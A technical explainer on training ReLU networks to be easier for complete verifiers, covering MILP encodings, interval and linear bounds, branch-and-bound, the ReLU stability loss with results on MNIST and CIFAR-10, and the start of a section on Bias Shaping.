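# Training neural networks to be easier for complete verifiers

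## How exact verification works and where its cost arises

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network has a stated property on every input in some region, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample of inputs. Given enough time, a complete verifier (also called an exact verifier) either proves the property or returns a counterexample, which is an input in the region that violates it. The time needed can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and verification can take hours for a single image. Researchers can reduce this time by building faster verifiers, or by changing the training, pruning or design of the network so that an existing verifier has less work to do. The second approach requires knowing what that work consists of.

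In an early application, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Much of the later work uses image classifiers, usually trained on MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and checks whether a small change to the image can change the predicted class. Fast verification is easy to achieve if nothing else matters, since a network that ignores its input is trivial to verify. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires a "verification-friendly" network to also have accuracy comparable to a conventionally trained network's and to resist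 attacks better.

### The network, the property and the margin

Most of this research concerns ReLU networks. Write h₀ = x for the input. Each hidden layer i computes a vector of pre-activations and then cuts off the negative ones:

zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, hᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0).

Here Wᵢ is a matrix of weights and bᵢ is a vector of biases. The function max(z, 0) is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron is "on" when z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and "off" when z is negative, in which case it outputs zero. The last layer has no ReLU. It outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

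The standard property is local robustness. Take a test image x with correct class t and a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to any input coordinate. The network is robust at x if it predicts t for every image x′ whose coordinates all lie within ε of those of x (and within the valid range for pixels). This becomes an optimisation problem for each wrong class c:

minimise f_t(x′) − f_c(x′) over all allowed x′.

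For each wrong class, the verifier minimizes the margin, which is the correct logit minus the wrong one, over the allowed perturbed inputs x′. If the minimum is positive for every wrong class, the network is robust at x. If it is negative for some class, the x′ that attains it is a counterexample, here called an adversarial example.

An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the minimum margin. A positive bound proves that the property holds, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum could still be positive. Incomplete methods can greatly underestimate robustness. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for small MNIST networks. The best certified distance from the incomplete methods they compared was less than half the exact distance.

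A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some inputs undecided. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust within the limit. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and too short a limit can make a robust network appear vulnerable. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) tested one MNIST network at ε = 0.1 with a limit of 120 seconds per image. Its verified accuracy was 91.58%. The counterexamples the verifier found showed that the true robust accuracy was at most 94.45%, and the verifier ran out of time on the remaining 2.87% of images.

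### One ReLU as four linear constraints

Without ReLUs the network would be linear, and a linear program would find the minimum margin quickly. Each ReLU's kink at zero prevents this. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) handles the kink by adding, for each ReLU, a variable a that is either 0 or 1.

The encoding needs pre-activation bounds, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z that hold over the whole input region. Given l < 0 < u, Tjeng and his co-authors replace h = max(z, 0) by a ∈ {0, 1} and four inequalities:

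- h ≥ z
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- h ≤ u·a

When a = 0, the last inequality gives h ≤ 0. Together with h ≥ 0, this makes the output zero, so h ≥ z allows only inputs for which z is not positive. The third inequality becomes h ≤ z − l, which excludes nothing because z is never below l. When a = 1, the third inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z, and the last becomes h ≤ u, which also excludes nothing. So a = 0 is the off state and a = 1 is the on state. Operations researchers call this a big-M encoding, after the large constant M that they conventionally use in place of l and u. Other activation functions need their own encodings.

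Many neurons need no 0/1 variable. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on throughout the region and h = z; if u ≤ 0, it is off throughout the region and h = 0. Such a neuron is called stable. A neuron is unstable if it can be either on or off within the region, but in practice verifiers count a neuron as unstable whenever its computed bounds straddle zero. If the bounds are loose, this count can include neurons that never switch.

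Solvers get their first estimate of the margin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. This is the linear relaxation. Eliminating a from the four inequalities leaves a triangle: h lies above 0, above z, and below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which is h = u(z − l)/(u − l). The triangle contains the true ReLU graph along with many points that no real input produces. Its vertical error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the line reaches

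−l·u / (u − l).

Errors of this kind add up over all unstable neurons and carry through to the output. The resulting difference between the linear relaxation's bound and the true optimum is the relaxation gap.

### Where the bounds come from

The cheapest bounds come from interval arithmetic, layer by layer. Split the weight matrix into its positive part W⁺ = max(W, 0) and its negative part W⁻ = min(W, 0). If the inputs to a layer lie between l′ and u′, its pre-activations lie between

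l = W⁺l′ + W⁻u′ + b and u = W⁺u′ + W⁻l′ + b.

The product of a weight and its input is smallest at the smallest input if the weight is positive, and at the largest input if the weight is negative. Replacing any negative bound with zero then gives the range of the layer's outputs, and the calculation repeats for the next layer.

For a neuron z = x₁ − x₂ + b with both inputs in [0, 1], the lower bound is b − 1, reached at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, and the upper bound is b + 1, reached at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

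| Bias b | Bounds on z | State | Largest error of the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | unstable | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | [−0.2, 1.8] | unstable | 0.18 |
| 1 | [0, 2] | stable (on) | 0 |

The interval has width 2 in every row, and only its position relative to zero changes. With b = 0.8 the neuron is off on just 2% of the input square, yet it still needs its own 0/1 variable. Halving both weights at b = 0 shrinks the bounds to [−0.5, 0.5] and reduces the error to 0.25, but the neuron stays unstable.

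For a neuron in the first layer, interval bounds are as tight as possible because the input coordinates vary independently. Deeper in the network, values depend on one another, and interval arithmetic does not account for these dependencies. For example, suppose t = x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−1, 1]. The sum ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) equals |t|, so it cannot exceed 1. But each ReLU separately ranges over [0, 1], so interval arithmetic puts the sum in [0, 2].

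Linear programming gives tighter bounds. For each neuron, the verifier solves two linear programs, one for the maximum and one for the minimum, subject to the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers. In the example, the two upper lines, (t + 1)/2 and (1 − t)/2, sum to 1 for every t, so the linear program returns the correct maximum. Keeping the 0/1 variables while bounding each neuron would give the best possible bounds, but solving the problem for each neuron could then take exponential time.

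Optimised linear bounds take more computation than interval arithmetic and less than linear programming. Each unstable ReLU gets the same upper line as before and a lower line αz, where α may be any number from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines backwards from the output leaves a single linear function of the input. Its minimum over a box has a closed formula, so no solver is needed and the computation suits a graphics processor (GPU). Every α gives a valid bound, but some give much better bounds than others, so the method adjusts the α values to raise the bound. In the example, the lower line for the sum is (α₁ − α₂)t. Its minimum is −1 when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and rises to the correct value of 0 when α₁ = α₂. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) gives a general bound of this type and proves that it never exceeds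 the optimum of the corresponding linear program, so at best it matches linear programming, with far less computation.

The effect of the choice of bounding method depends on the layer's depth. In an MNIST network at ε = 0.1, Xiao and his co-authors counted an average of 61 unstable neurons in the first layer whichever method they used. In the second layer, they counted 188 with interval arithmetic and 185 with the verifier's own bounds, which use linear programming. In the third, they counted 70 with interval arithmetic and 32 with the verifier's bounds.

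A MILP verifier's runtime therefore consists of build time, spent computing the bounds and setting up the program, and solve time, spent solving it. When the bounds are good, computing them can take nearly all of the runtime. Tjeng and colleagues reduce build time by starting with interval arithmetic and using linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undecided. On a small convolutional MNIST network, this cut mean build time from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds per image, while solve time was about a tenth of a second either way.

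### Branch-and-bound

A MILP solver first solves the linear relaxation of the whole problem and searches only if the result does not settle the property. A positive minimum margin proves robustness, because the relaxation can only underestimate the true margin. If the minimum is negative and every a equals 0 or 1, the solution corresponds to a real input that is a counterexample. Otherwise, the solver picks a fractional a and creates two subproblems, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1. It bounds each subproblem, discards those with a positive bound, and splits the rest. The subproblems form a tree, and the solver solves a linear program at each node it explores.

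GPU verifiers run the same loop with bounds that are somewhat weaker but take much less computation. A prominent example is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2024 VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. It splits on the sign of a pre-activation, with z ≤ 0 in one branch and z ≥ 0 in the other. It then bounds the subproblems with optimised linear bounds instead of linear programs, which Zhou and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for the larger networks. Another family of verifiers grew out of Reluplex, which extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex temporarily allows ReLU constraints to be violated, repairs them one by one, and splits a neuron only when repair fails.

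The order of splits matters a lot because fixing one neuron narrows the possible values of others, some of which may then become stable without a split of their own. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou et al., 2026) tries out splits two levels deep near the top of the tree before committing to one, and solves up to 57% more instances than the usual selection rules. Verifiers can also carry information from one branch to another. Suppose the bound proves the property whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any remaining counterexample must then have at least one of them on, so the verifier can require a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1 everywhere else in the tree, where aᵢ is 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. Zhou and his co-authors collect such inequalities, called cutting planes, during the search.

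### The worst case and the usual case

Once every unstable neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear on the part of the region where those states occur, and one linear program finds the minimum margin there. With k unstable neurons, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of states, so at most 2ᵏ linear programs are needed. Stable neurons do not add to this count. The role of k is consistent with a complexity result by Sälzer and Lange (2022), who show in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit.

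Without such a limit, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues stated this result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired gaps in the proof. Half of the result is that a claimed answer is easy to check. The original argument was to guess a violating input and run the network on it, but the numbers in that input might take too long to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the on/off states and use a linear program to find the input, which implies that an input of manageable size exists.

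The other half is that the problem is at least as hard as 3SAT, the standard problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses with three terms each. The proof builds a network out of the clauses. For inputs restricted to 0 and 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 exactly when at least one input is 1, so it computes a logical "or". Summing these outputs shows whether all clauses hold. Because the network's inputs are real-valued, the proof must also restrict them to 0 or 1. The component that Katz and his co-authors designed for this also accepts every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replace it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also show that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output, so a shallow architecture alone does not remove the hardness.

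These statements are about the worst possible network. Trained networks are mostly easier to verify, though how much easier varies, as a selection of measurements by Tjeng et al. shows. They used an ε of 0.1 for the MNIST networks and 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 network, and limited solve time to 1,200 seconds per image.

| Network and training method | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Nodes explored (mean) | Nodes explored (median) | Time per image (mean, s) |
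|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, linear-programming bound | 4,804 | 121 | 1.9 | 0 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 750 | 0 | 136 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, linear-programming bound | 48,064 | 312 | 8.2 | 0 | 46 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 4,641 | 39 | 312 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, linear-programming bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 41 | 0 | 15 |

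With 121 unstable neurons, the solver would have to check about 2.7 × 10³⁶ combinations in the worst case. On this network, it explored fewer than two nodes on average, and none on more than 95% of images, because the relaxation was already tight enough without a split. Output bounds also reduced the work by ruling out between six and seven of the nine wrong classes before the search began.

The first two rows give the clearest comparison because the architecture is identical and only the training differs. The adversarially trained network had between four and five times as many unstable neurons and took almost forty times as long. Its median is still zero nodes, but a minority of hard images raises the mean, with more than 3,500 nodes at the 95th percentile and more than 20,000 at the 99th. The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of verification time, since the network with 500 is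 the slowest of the five. The fast CIFAR-10 result is somewhat suspect because many of the queries may have been trivial. That network misclassifies 73% of test images before any perturbation, and an image that is already misclassified is its own counterexample.

### What training can change

The total time for one query is the build time plus the number of nodes explored multiplied by the time per node. Three properties of the trained network affect this total.

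The number of unstable neurons, k, limits the size of the search tree. Each split fixes the state of at least one of them, so no branch has more than k splits and there are at most 2^k cases. Each neuron that training makes stable halves this limit, though the actual search may shrink by much less.

The width of the bounds determines how soon a branch closes. For bounds centred on zero, the largest error of the relaxation is a quarter of the width. For other bounds, it also depends on how far the interval reaches across zero, as in the example of the neuron with b = 0.8. Smaller errors give a better estimate of the margin at each node, so fewer nodes need splitting. Tjeng et al. tested the effect of looser constants directly by replacing l and u in the encoding with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u, without changing the network. Mean solve time rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds, and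 the mean number of nodes rose from 1.9 to 1,279. Part of that increase probably came from additional unstable neurons, because loose constants in early layers also loosen the bounds computed for later ones. The relation is less consistent for GPU verifiers. Davis et al. point out that α,β-CROWN's rule for choosing lower lines can sometimes give a looser result after a pre-activation bound has become tighter.

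The number of nonzero weights sets the size of each linear program, since every nonzero weight is a term in some constraint. Xiao and colleagues observed that build time depended mainly on the bounding method and on the sparsity of the weights. Sparsity acts on the bounds as well. Subtracting the two interval formulas gives, for a single neuron,

u − l = Σⱼ |wⱼ|(u′ⱼ − l′ⱼ),

which in the first layer is at most 2ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Removing a weight therefore narrows the interval, and sometimes it makes the neuron stable outright: delete x₂ from the worked example with b = 0, and z = x₁ is never negative.

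A training method also needs a gradient for the quantity it tries to reduce. Tsay (2026) explains in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* that interval bounds provide one with little computation, because their formulas contain only linear maps and maxima, the same operations as the network itself. Solving two linear programs per neuron at every training step would take far more computation. Interval bounds are loose, but they never classify an unstable neuron as stable, so a penalty based on them applies to every unstable neuron, though also to some stable ones.

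The three quantities together do not fully predict solve time. Xiao and his co-authors found that it correlated strongly with the number of 0/1 variables and with the total number of variables, but some of their MILPs were slow despite having few 0/1 variables, and they left the cause as an open question. In their results, two MNIST networks with the same architecture, trained for ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, both averaged about 101 unstable neurons, but their mean solve times were 0.49 and 2.78 seconds. A CIFAR-10 network with an average of only 54 took 22 seconds, about three of which came from timeouts. A small margin may be part of the cause. If the true minimum margin is barely above zero, even a small relaxation gap leaves the bound negative, and the solver has to keep splitting until the gap is almost gone.

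## The ReLU stability loss

Xiao and colleagues add a penalty during training to reduce the number of unstable neurons. This penalty, called the ReLU stability loss or RS loss, is high for an unstable neuron and low for a stable one. It depends only on l and u for each hidden neuron, so it can be added to almost any training procedure. Liu and colleagues later used it as the closest baseline for their own method.

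### From a sign test to a usable gradient

The product sign(u)·sign(l) is an exact test of stability: it is 1 for a stable neuron and −1 for an unstable one. Gradient descent cannot use this test, though. Training adjusts each weight according to how the loss responds to a tiny change in it, and a tiny change almost never flips a sign, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Xiao and his co-authors therefore substitute the smooth function

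−tanh(1 + u·l),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. They describe it as an approximation of the sign product. Strictly, it approximates the negative of that product, which is what a penalty needs, because training minimises it and stable neurons should get the low values. The sign form of the penalty in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) includes the minus sign.

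The full training objective is

adversarial loss + λ₁ · (sum of absolute weights) + λ · (sum of −tanh(1 + u·l) over all hidden neurons).

The adversarial loss comes from adversarial training, in which an attack searches the allowed region around each training image for a perturbation that raises the classification error, and the network learns from the perturbed image. The sum of absolute weights encourages sparsity. The coefficient λ was about 0.0001 on MNIST and 0.001 or 0.002 on CIFAR-10, where RS loss was applied only in the last fifth of training to save time. λ is the same for every neuron. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a variant that weights the loss most heavily on the channels that matter least to the network.

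The effect of the penalty on a neuron follows from its gradient. The derivative of tanh(s) is 1/cosh²(s), so the chain rule gives, for one neuron,

∂/∂u = −l·g and ∂/∂l = −u·g, where g = 1/cosh²(1 + u·l).

An unstable neuron has a negative l and a positive u, so gradient descent raises l and lowers u. The push on each bound is proportional to the size of the other, so the bound closer to zero gets the stronger push. For the neuron from the earlier example, with bounds [−0.2, 1.8], g is about 0.68, and the gradient has magnitude 1.23 for l but only 0.14 for u. Training therefore pushes this neuron towards being always on, which is the closer of its two stable states.

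If m is the midpoint of the interval and w is half its width, then u·l = m² − w², so the penalty falls when the midpoint moves away from zero and when the interval narrows. A neuron with bounds [−1, 1] has its midpoint at zero, so the penalty doesn't push the midpoint in either direction, but any small shift away from zero then grows.

The trouble is the factor g, which depends heavily on the product u·l:

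| u·l | Penalty | g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (stable) | −0.964 | 0.071 |
| 0 (just stable) | −0.762 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.762 | 0.42 |
| −5 | 0.9993 | 0.0013 |
| −10 | 1.0000 | 0.00000006 |

At u·l = −10 the argument of tanh is −9, where the derivative of tanh is 1/cosh²(9), or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The penalty is at its maximum there, but its gradient is too small to help training reduce it. A neuron centred on zero reaches this point when its bounds are about ±3.2. A neuron with bounds [−100, 0.1] has the same product, although its upper bound is only 0.1 from stability. RS loss therefore works best on moderately unstable neurons and has almost no effect on the most unstable ones. Tsay, who trained networks for optimisation problems rather than robustness, found RS loss consistently worse than a penalty on the distance to stability, and suggested that a weaker gradient signal was the reason.

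A second weakness is that the penalty depends on the scale of a neuron, although stability does not. Halving a neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. If the neuron's bounds were [−1, 1], they become [−0.5, 0.5], and the penalty falls from 0 to −0.64, but the neuron is as unstable as before. Training can therefore lower the penalty towards −0.76 without making the network any easier to verify. Only stable neurons can have penalties between −0.76 and −1.

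The method worked in the experiments below despite both weaknesses. The objective's penalty on absolute weights probably helps by keeping the bounds fairly narrow, which keeps u·l in the range where g is usable. Adversarial training has a similar effect. In a linear network, an attack can change an output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against attacks also holds that sum down.

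### Tighter interval bounds during training

Training has to compute l and u for every neuron and every image at every step. Xiao and colleagues use either the plain interval arithmetic described earlier, which they call naive, or an improved version that recovers some of the dependencies between neurons. The improvement relies on always-on neurons, since two linear layers with only such neurons between them merge into one.

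Their example has one input x in [0, 1] and two hidden neurons, with pre-activations x + 2 and −x + 2. The output is the sum of the two ReLUs. Naive interval arithmetic gives the ranges [2, 3] and [1, 2] for the hidden neurons and adds them to get [3, 5] for the output. But both hidden neurons are always on, so the output is

(x + 2) + (−x + 2) = 4

for every input. The x terms cancel, and the interval shrinks to the exact value.

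To do this in general, split the weight matrix Wᵢ into a part A, which holds the columns for always-on neurons of the previous layer, and a part N, which holds the other columns. For the always-on neurons, substitute their linear formula:

zᵢ = N·hᵢ₋₁ + (A·Wᵢ₋₁)·hᵢ₋₂ + A·bᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ.

Interval arithmetic now applies to the matrices N and A·Wᵢ₋₁. Opposite contributions cancel in the product A·Wᵢ₋₁ before any bounds are applied. In the example, A is (1, 1) and the first layer's weights are 1 and −1, so the product is zero and only the bias of 4 remains. The same substitution can continue back through all earlier layers. It doesn't help with unstable neurons, so for ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), with t between −1 and 1, the improved version still returns [0, 2].

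Computing tighter bounds takes more memory and time than computing naive ones. The set of neurons that are always on differs from image to image, so training has to multiply whole matrices where the naive method multiplies a matrix by a vector. For a network with d layers, the number of extra matrix products grows with d². On CIFAR-10, Xiao et al. had to cut the batch size from 128 images to 16, and they went back to naive bounds for their larger networks.

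In return, the counts come closer to the verifier's. In the third layer of the MNIST network compared earlier (ε = 0.1), improved bounds cut the count from 70 to 43, compared with the verifier's 32. At ε = 0.3, the naive count of 48 was already closer to the verifier's 41, and improved bounds cut it only to 46.

Both versions overestimate instability because each neuron's computed interval contains its true range, so it straddles zero whenever the true range does. This is safe for a penalty, since reducing the number of neurons counted as unstable lowers the upper bound on the number that really are.

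Overestimated bounds can make RS loss penalise neurons that are already stable. Suppose the output of the two-neuron example is shifted by −3.5 and fed into a ReLU. The ReLU's true input is always 0.5, so the neuron is stable, but naive bounds give [−0.5, 1.5] and RS loss penalises it. Loose bounds can also leave an unstable neuron with hardly any gradient, even though it still counts in the loss, because a wider interval makes u·l more negative and moves the neuron towards the flat part of the curve. The bounds are also computed for one radius, and Liu and colleagues point out that verification suffers when the radius later changes.

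### Control networks against RS networks

To measure the effect of RS loss, Xiao and colleagues trained a pair of networks for each of five combinations of dataset and radius. All ten networks are small, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and then a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. The control network in each pair uses adversarial training, the sparsity steps and the removal of rarely used ReLUs, and the other network adds RS loss with improved interval bounds. The comparison therefore shows what RS loss contributes beyond several other measures that speed up verification.

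The verifier is the MILP program of Tjeng and colleagues, with linear-programming bounds. It runs on eight processor cores over all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. A timeout counts as 120 seconds in the mean solve time. In the table, the upper bound on robust accuracy is the share of images for which the verifier found no counterexample, so it exceeds verified accuracy by the share of images that timed out.

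| Setting | Network | Unstable neurons (mean) | Solve time (mean, s) | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Upper bound on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | control | 278 | 6.43 | 98.94% | 91.58% | 94.45% |
| | RS | 101 | 0.49 | 98.68% | 94.33% | 94.38% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | control | 198 | 9.41 | 98.40% | 86.45% | 90.71% |
| | RS | 108 | 1.13 | 98.10% | 89.79% | 89.98% |
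| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | control | 161 | 11.80 | 97.75% | 77.99% | 83.83% |
| | RS | 102 | 2.78 | 97.33% | 80.68% | 81.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | control | 360 | 21.75 | 64.64% | 45.53% | 50.23% |
| | RS | 234 | 13.50 | 61.12% | 45.93% | 47.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | control | 666 | 82.91 | 50.69% | 7.09% | 33.46% |
| | RS | 54 | 22.33 | 40.45% | 20.27% | 22.74% |

On MNIST, the ReLU stability loss cut solve time by a factor of 13 at ε = 0.1, 8 at ε = 0.2 and 4 at ε = 0.3, while lowering test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Most of the reduction in unstable neurons came from the second layer, where the mean count at ε = 0.1 fell from 185 to 65. At ε = 0.2, the mean count rose from 17 to 30 in the first layer but fell from 143 to 54 in the second.

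These factors probably understate the difference in search time, because the search was stopped after 120 seconds per image. At ε = 0.1, the control network timed out on 2.87% of images and the RS network on only 0.05%. The control's timeouts, counted as 120 seconds each, make up more than half of its 6.43-second mean, which would be higher by an unknown amount without the limit.

The total time per image also includes build time, which at ε = 0.1 fell only from 9.61 to 4.98 seconds. The total therefore fell from about 16 seconds to 5.5, a factor of 3, while solve time alone fell by a factor of 13. The total fell by a factor of 3.0 at ε = 0.2 and 2.4 at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it fell by a factor of only 1.3 at ε = 2/255, where the RS network still took 53 seconds to build, and by 2.6 at ε = 8/255.

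Verified accuracy rose in all five settings, but on MNIST the networks may not have become more robust. At ε = 0.1, the possible range for the RS network's true robust accuracy lies within the control's wider range, so the two could be equally robust. The 2.75-point gain in verified accuracy could come entirely from images that the verifier now has time to finish checking. Under a 40-step gradient attack, the two networks had almost identical accuracies, 95.12% and 95.13%.

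The RS loss is a poor tradeoff on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The RS network's test accuracy was 3.5 points lower, while its verified accuracy was only 0.4 points higher and its solve time fell by little more than a third.

The bounds used during training also matter, though not consistently. Xiao and his co-authors also trained RS networks with naive interval arithmetic. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the result was still good, with 158 unstable neurons and a solve time of 0.96 seconds. At ε = 0.2 and 0.3, these networks had more unstable neurons than the controls (217 against 198, and 179 against 161) and lower verified accuracy. Saturation of the penalty under wider bounds may partly explain this. But on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the naive version produced fewer unstable neurons than the improved one (170 against 234) and lower test accuracy (57.83% against 61.12%).

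Even in 2018, other methods verified more images in some settings. The main competitors were certified training methods, which train a network directly on computed bounds for its outputs. Xiao and colleagues list competing results of up to 96.60% on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 82.00% at ε = 0.3. Both are somewhat higher than the results for their own small networks, though the competing figures cover only 500 images. The gap was wide on CIFAR-10, where the competing methods reached 53.89% at ε = 2/255 and 35.20% at about 8/255, compared with 45.93% and 20.27% for Xiao and colleagues. The gap at 2/255 has since grown. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, measured 58.30% verified accuracy and 70.99% test accuracy for a recent certified training method, though they used a different small network and the first 1,000 test images.

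### Turning up the weight

The coefficient λ lets the user choose how much accuracy to give up. Xiao and colleagues trained six MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 that differ only in λ, from 0 (the control) to 0.0005. Networks trained with a larger λ had fewer unstable neurons, and the verifier solved them faster. The network with λ = 0.0005 had 16% as many unstable neurons as the control, and the verifier solved it 65 times faster. Its test accuracy was one percentage point lower.

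The control misclassified only 1.06% of test images, so losing one point of accuracy nearly doubled the error rate. The RS network in the table, with λ = 0.00012, is a more moderate choice. It has 36% as many unstable neurons as the control and gives a 13-fold speedup, but makes about a quarter more errors. The strongest setting, with λ roughly four times larger, cuts solve time by another factor of five. There is not much reason to use it with this verifier, because at λ = 0.00012 the build time was already ten times the solve time, so even a solve time of zero would shorten the total by only about 9%.

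### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

The largest gain in verified accuracy came at ε = 8/255, where RS loss cut the mean number of unstable neurons from 666 to 54 and raised verified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%. This gain is also the hardest to interpret, because test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and the verifier's upper bound on robust accuracy fell from 33.46% to 22.74%.

Timeouts explain most of the control's low score. The verifier left more than a quarter of the control's images undecided after 120 seconds, compared with 2.5% for the RS network. The control's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 7.09% to 31.28%, while the RS network's is between 20.27% and 22.74%. The control's upper limit is its accuracy under the gradient attack, which is a tighter limit here than the verifier's.

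So the RS network was most likely less robust than the control, even though the verifier proved more about it. The control did better both on clean images and under attack (31.28% against 26.78%). The ranges overlap, though, so the figures do not settle it. If the control was no more robust than the RS network, the attack on the control must have missed a counterexample on at least 8.5% of all test images, compared with between 4.0% and 6.5% on the RS network. That is possible, since the same attack missed at least 10% on the MNIST RS network at ε = 0.3.

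The ranking of the two networks by verified accuracy also depends on the time limit. A longer limit or a faster verifier could raise the control's verified accuracy substantially, but the RS network's cannot exceed 22.74%. The RS network is better for someone who needs proofs within two minutes per image, but the control is probably better for someone who wants a classifier that withstands attacks, whether or not its robustness is proved.

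Xiao and his co-authors suspect that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier needs more unstable neurons than an MNIST one. The network they trained with naive bounds at the same radius is consistent with this. It had 278 unstable neurons, five times as many as the RS network with improved bounds, and a test accuracy of 46.19%. Its verified accuracy was 18.90%, only 1.4 percentage points below that of the improved-bounds network. The upper bound on its verified accuracy was 26.07%, so it might overtake the improved-bounds network with more solving time.

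## Bias shifting, pruning of unstable neurons and the choice of bounds

Xiao and colleagues tested one penalty with one verifier. Their penalty has almost no gradient for very unstable neurons, and tighter bounds during training did not consistently reduce the number of unstable neurons. Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) worked on both problems in *Training for Verification*. They designed two methods, Bias Shaping and Stable Pruning, that change a neuron directly, without a gradient. They paired each of these methods, and RS loss, with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable, and tested the 18 combinations with three verifiers.

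### Six ways to estimate stability

Verification is done on regions around test images, but every estimator relies on training images, so a neuron that is stable around all the training images can still be unstable around a test image.

Two of the estimators use samples. SDD (Sampled Dataset Distribution) uses each neuron's pre-activations on the current mini-batch, the small group of training images that the network processes in one step. Training computes these values anyway, so SDD takes almost no extra time. But it ignores the perturbation radius, so a neuron whose pre-activation is 0.01 on every image looks always on, even if a tiny perturbation would switch it off.

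SAD (Sampled Adjacent Distribution) also draws points from within the perturbation radius of each training image and runs the network on them. These samples still miss most of the range of values a neuron can take. For example, if a first-layer MNIST neuron has 784 weights with the same absolute value w, its pre-activation can move by up to 784·ε·w in either direction, but only if every pixel moves by the full ε and all the changes push the pre-activation the same way. If the pixels move independently and uniformly at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the standard deviation is only about 16·ε·w. A sample four standard deviations out, roughly a one-in-16,000 event, gets about 8% of the way to the true bound.

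The other four estimators bound a whole region at once. They never miss a neuron that is unstable around a training image, but they count some stable neurons as unstable.

- NIP (Naive Interval Propagation) is the plain interval arithmetic described earlier.
- SIP (Symbolic Interval Propagation) keeps each neuron's bounds as linear expressions in the network's inputs and turns them into numbers only to check stability. Opposite terms can therefore cancel first.
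- ALR uses the linear bounds of auto_LiRPA, a software library that also underlies α,β-CROWN.
- ALRo also optimises the slopes of the lower lines, the α values introduced earlier.

A small example shows both kinds of error. Adding a bias b to the earlier sum gives z = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) + b, with t between −1 and 1. The true range of z is [b, 1 + b]. Suppose a sampling method draws t = 0.5 and t = −0.3.

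| Bias b | True range | Range of the two samples | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | [−1.2, −0.2], stable | [−0.9, −0.7], stable | [−1.2, 0.8], unstable | [−1.2, −0.2], stable |
| −0.9 | [−0.9, 0.1], unstable | [−0.6, −0.4], stable | [−0.9, 1.1], unstable | [−0.9, 0.1], unstable |

Interval arithmetic is wrong in the first row, and sampling is wrong in the second. The linear bounds are exact here, but they too are loose in general.

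### Bias Shaping

A neuron's bias moves its whole interval up or down without changing the width. Bias Shaping uses this to push nearly stable neurons over the line. Once every few mini-batches, it does the following:

1. It estimates l and u for every neuron and keeps the neurons with l below zero and u above zero.
2. It computes each one's distance to stability, which is the smaller of |l| and u.
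3. It selects the neurons with the smallest distances, up to a set percentage and below a threshold that adapts during training.
4. If u is the closer bound, it subtracts u from the bias, so the neuron is always off. If l is closer, it adds |l|, so the neuron is always on.

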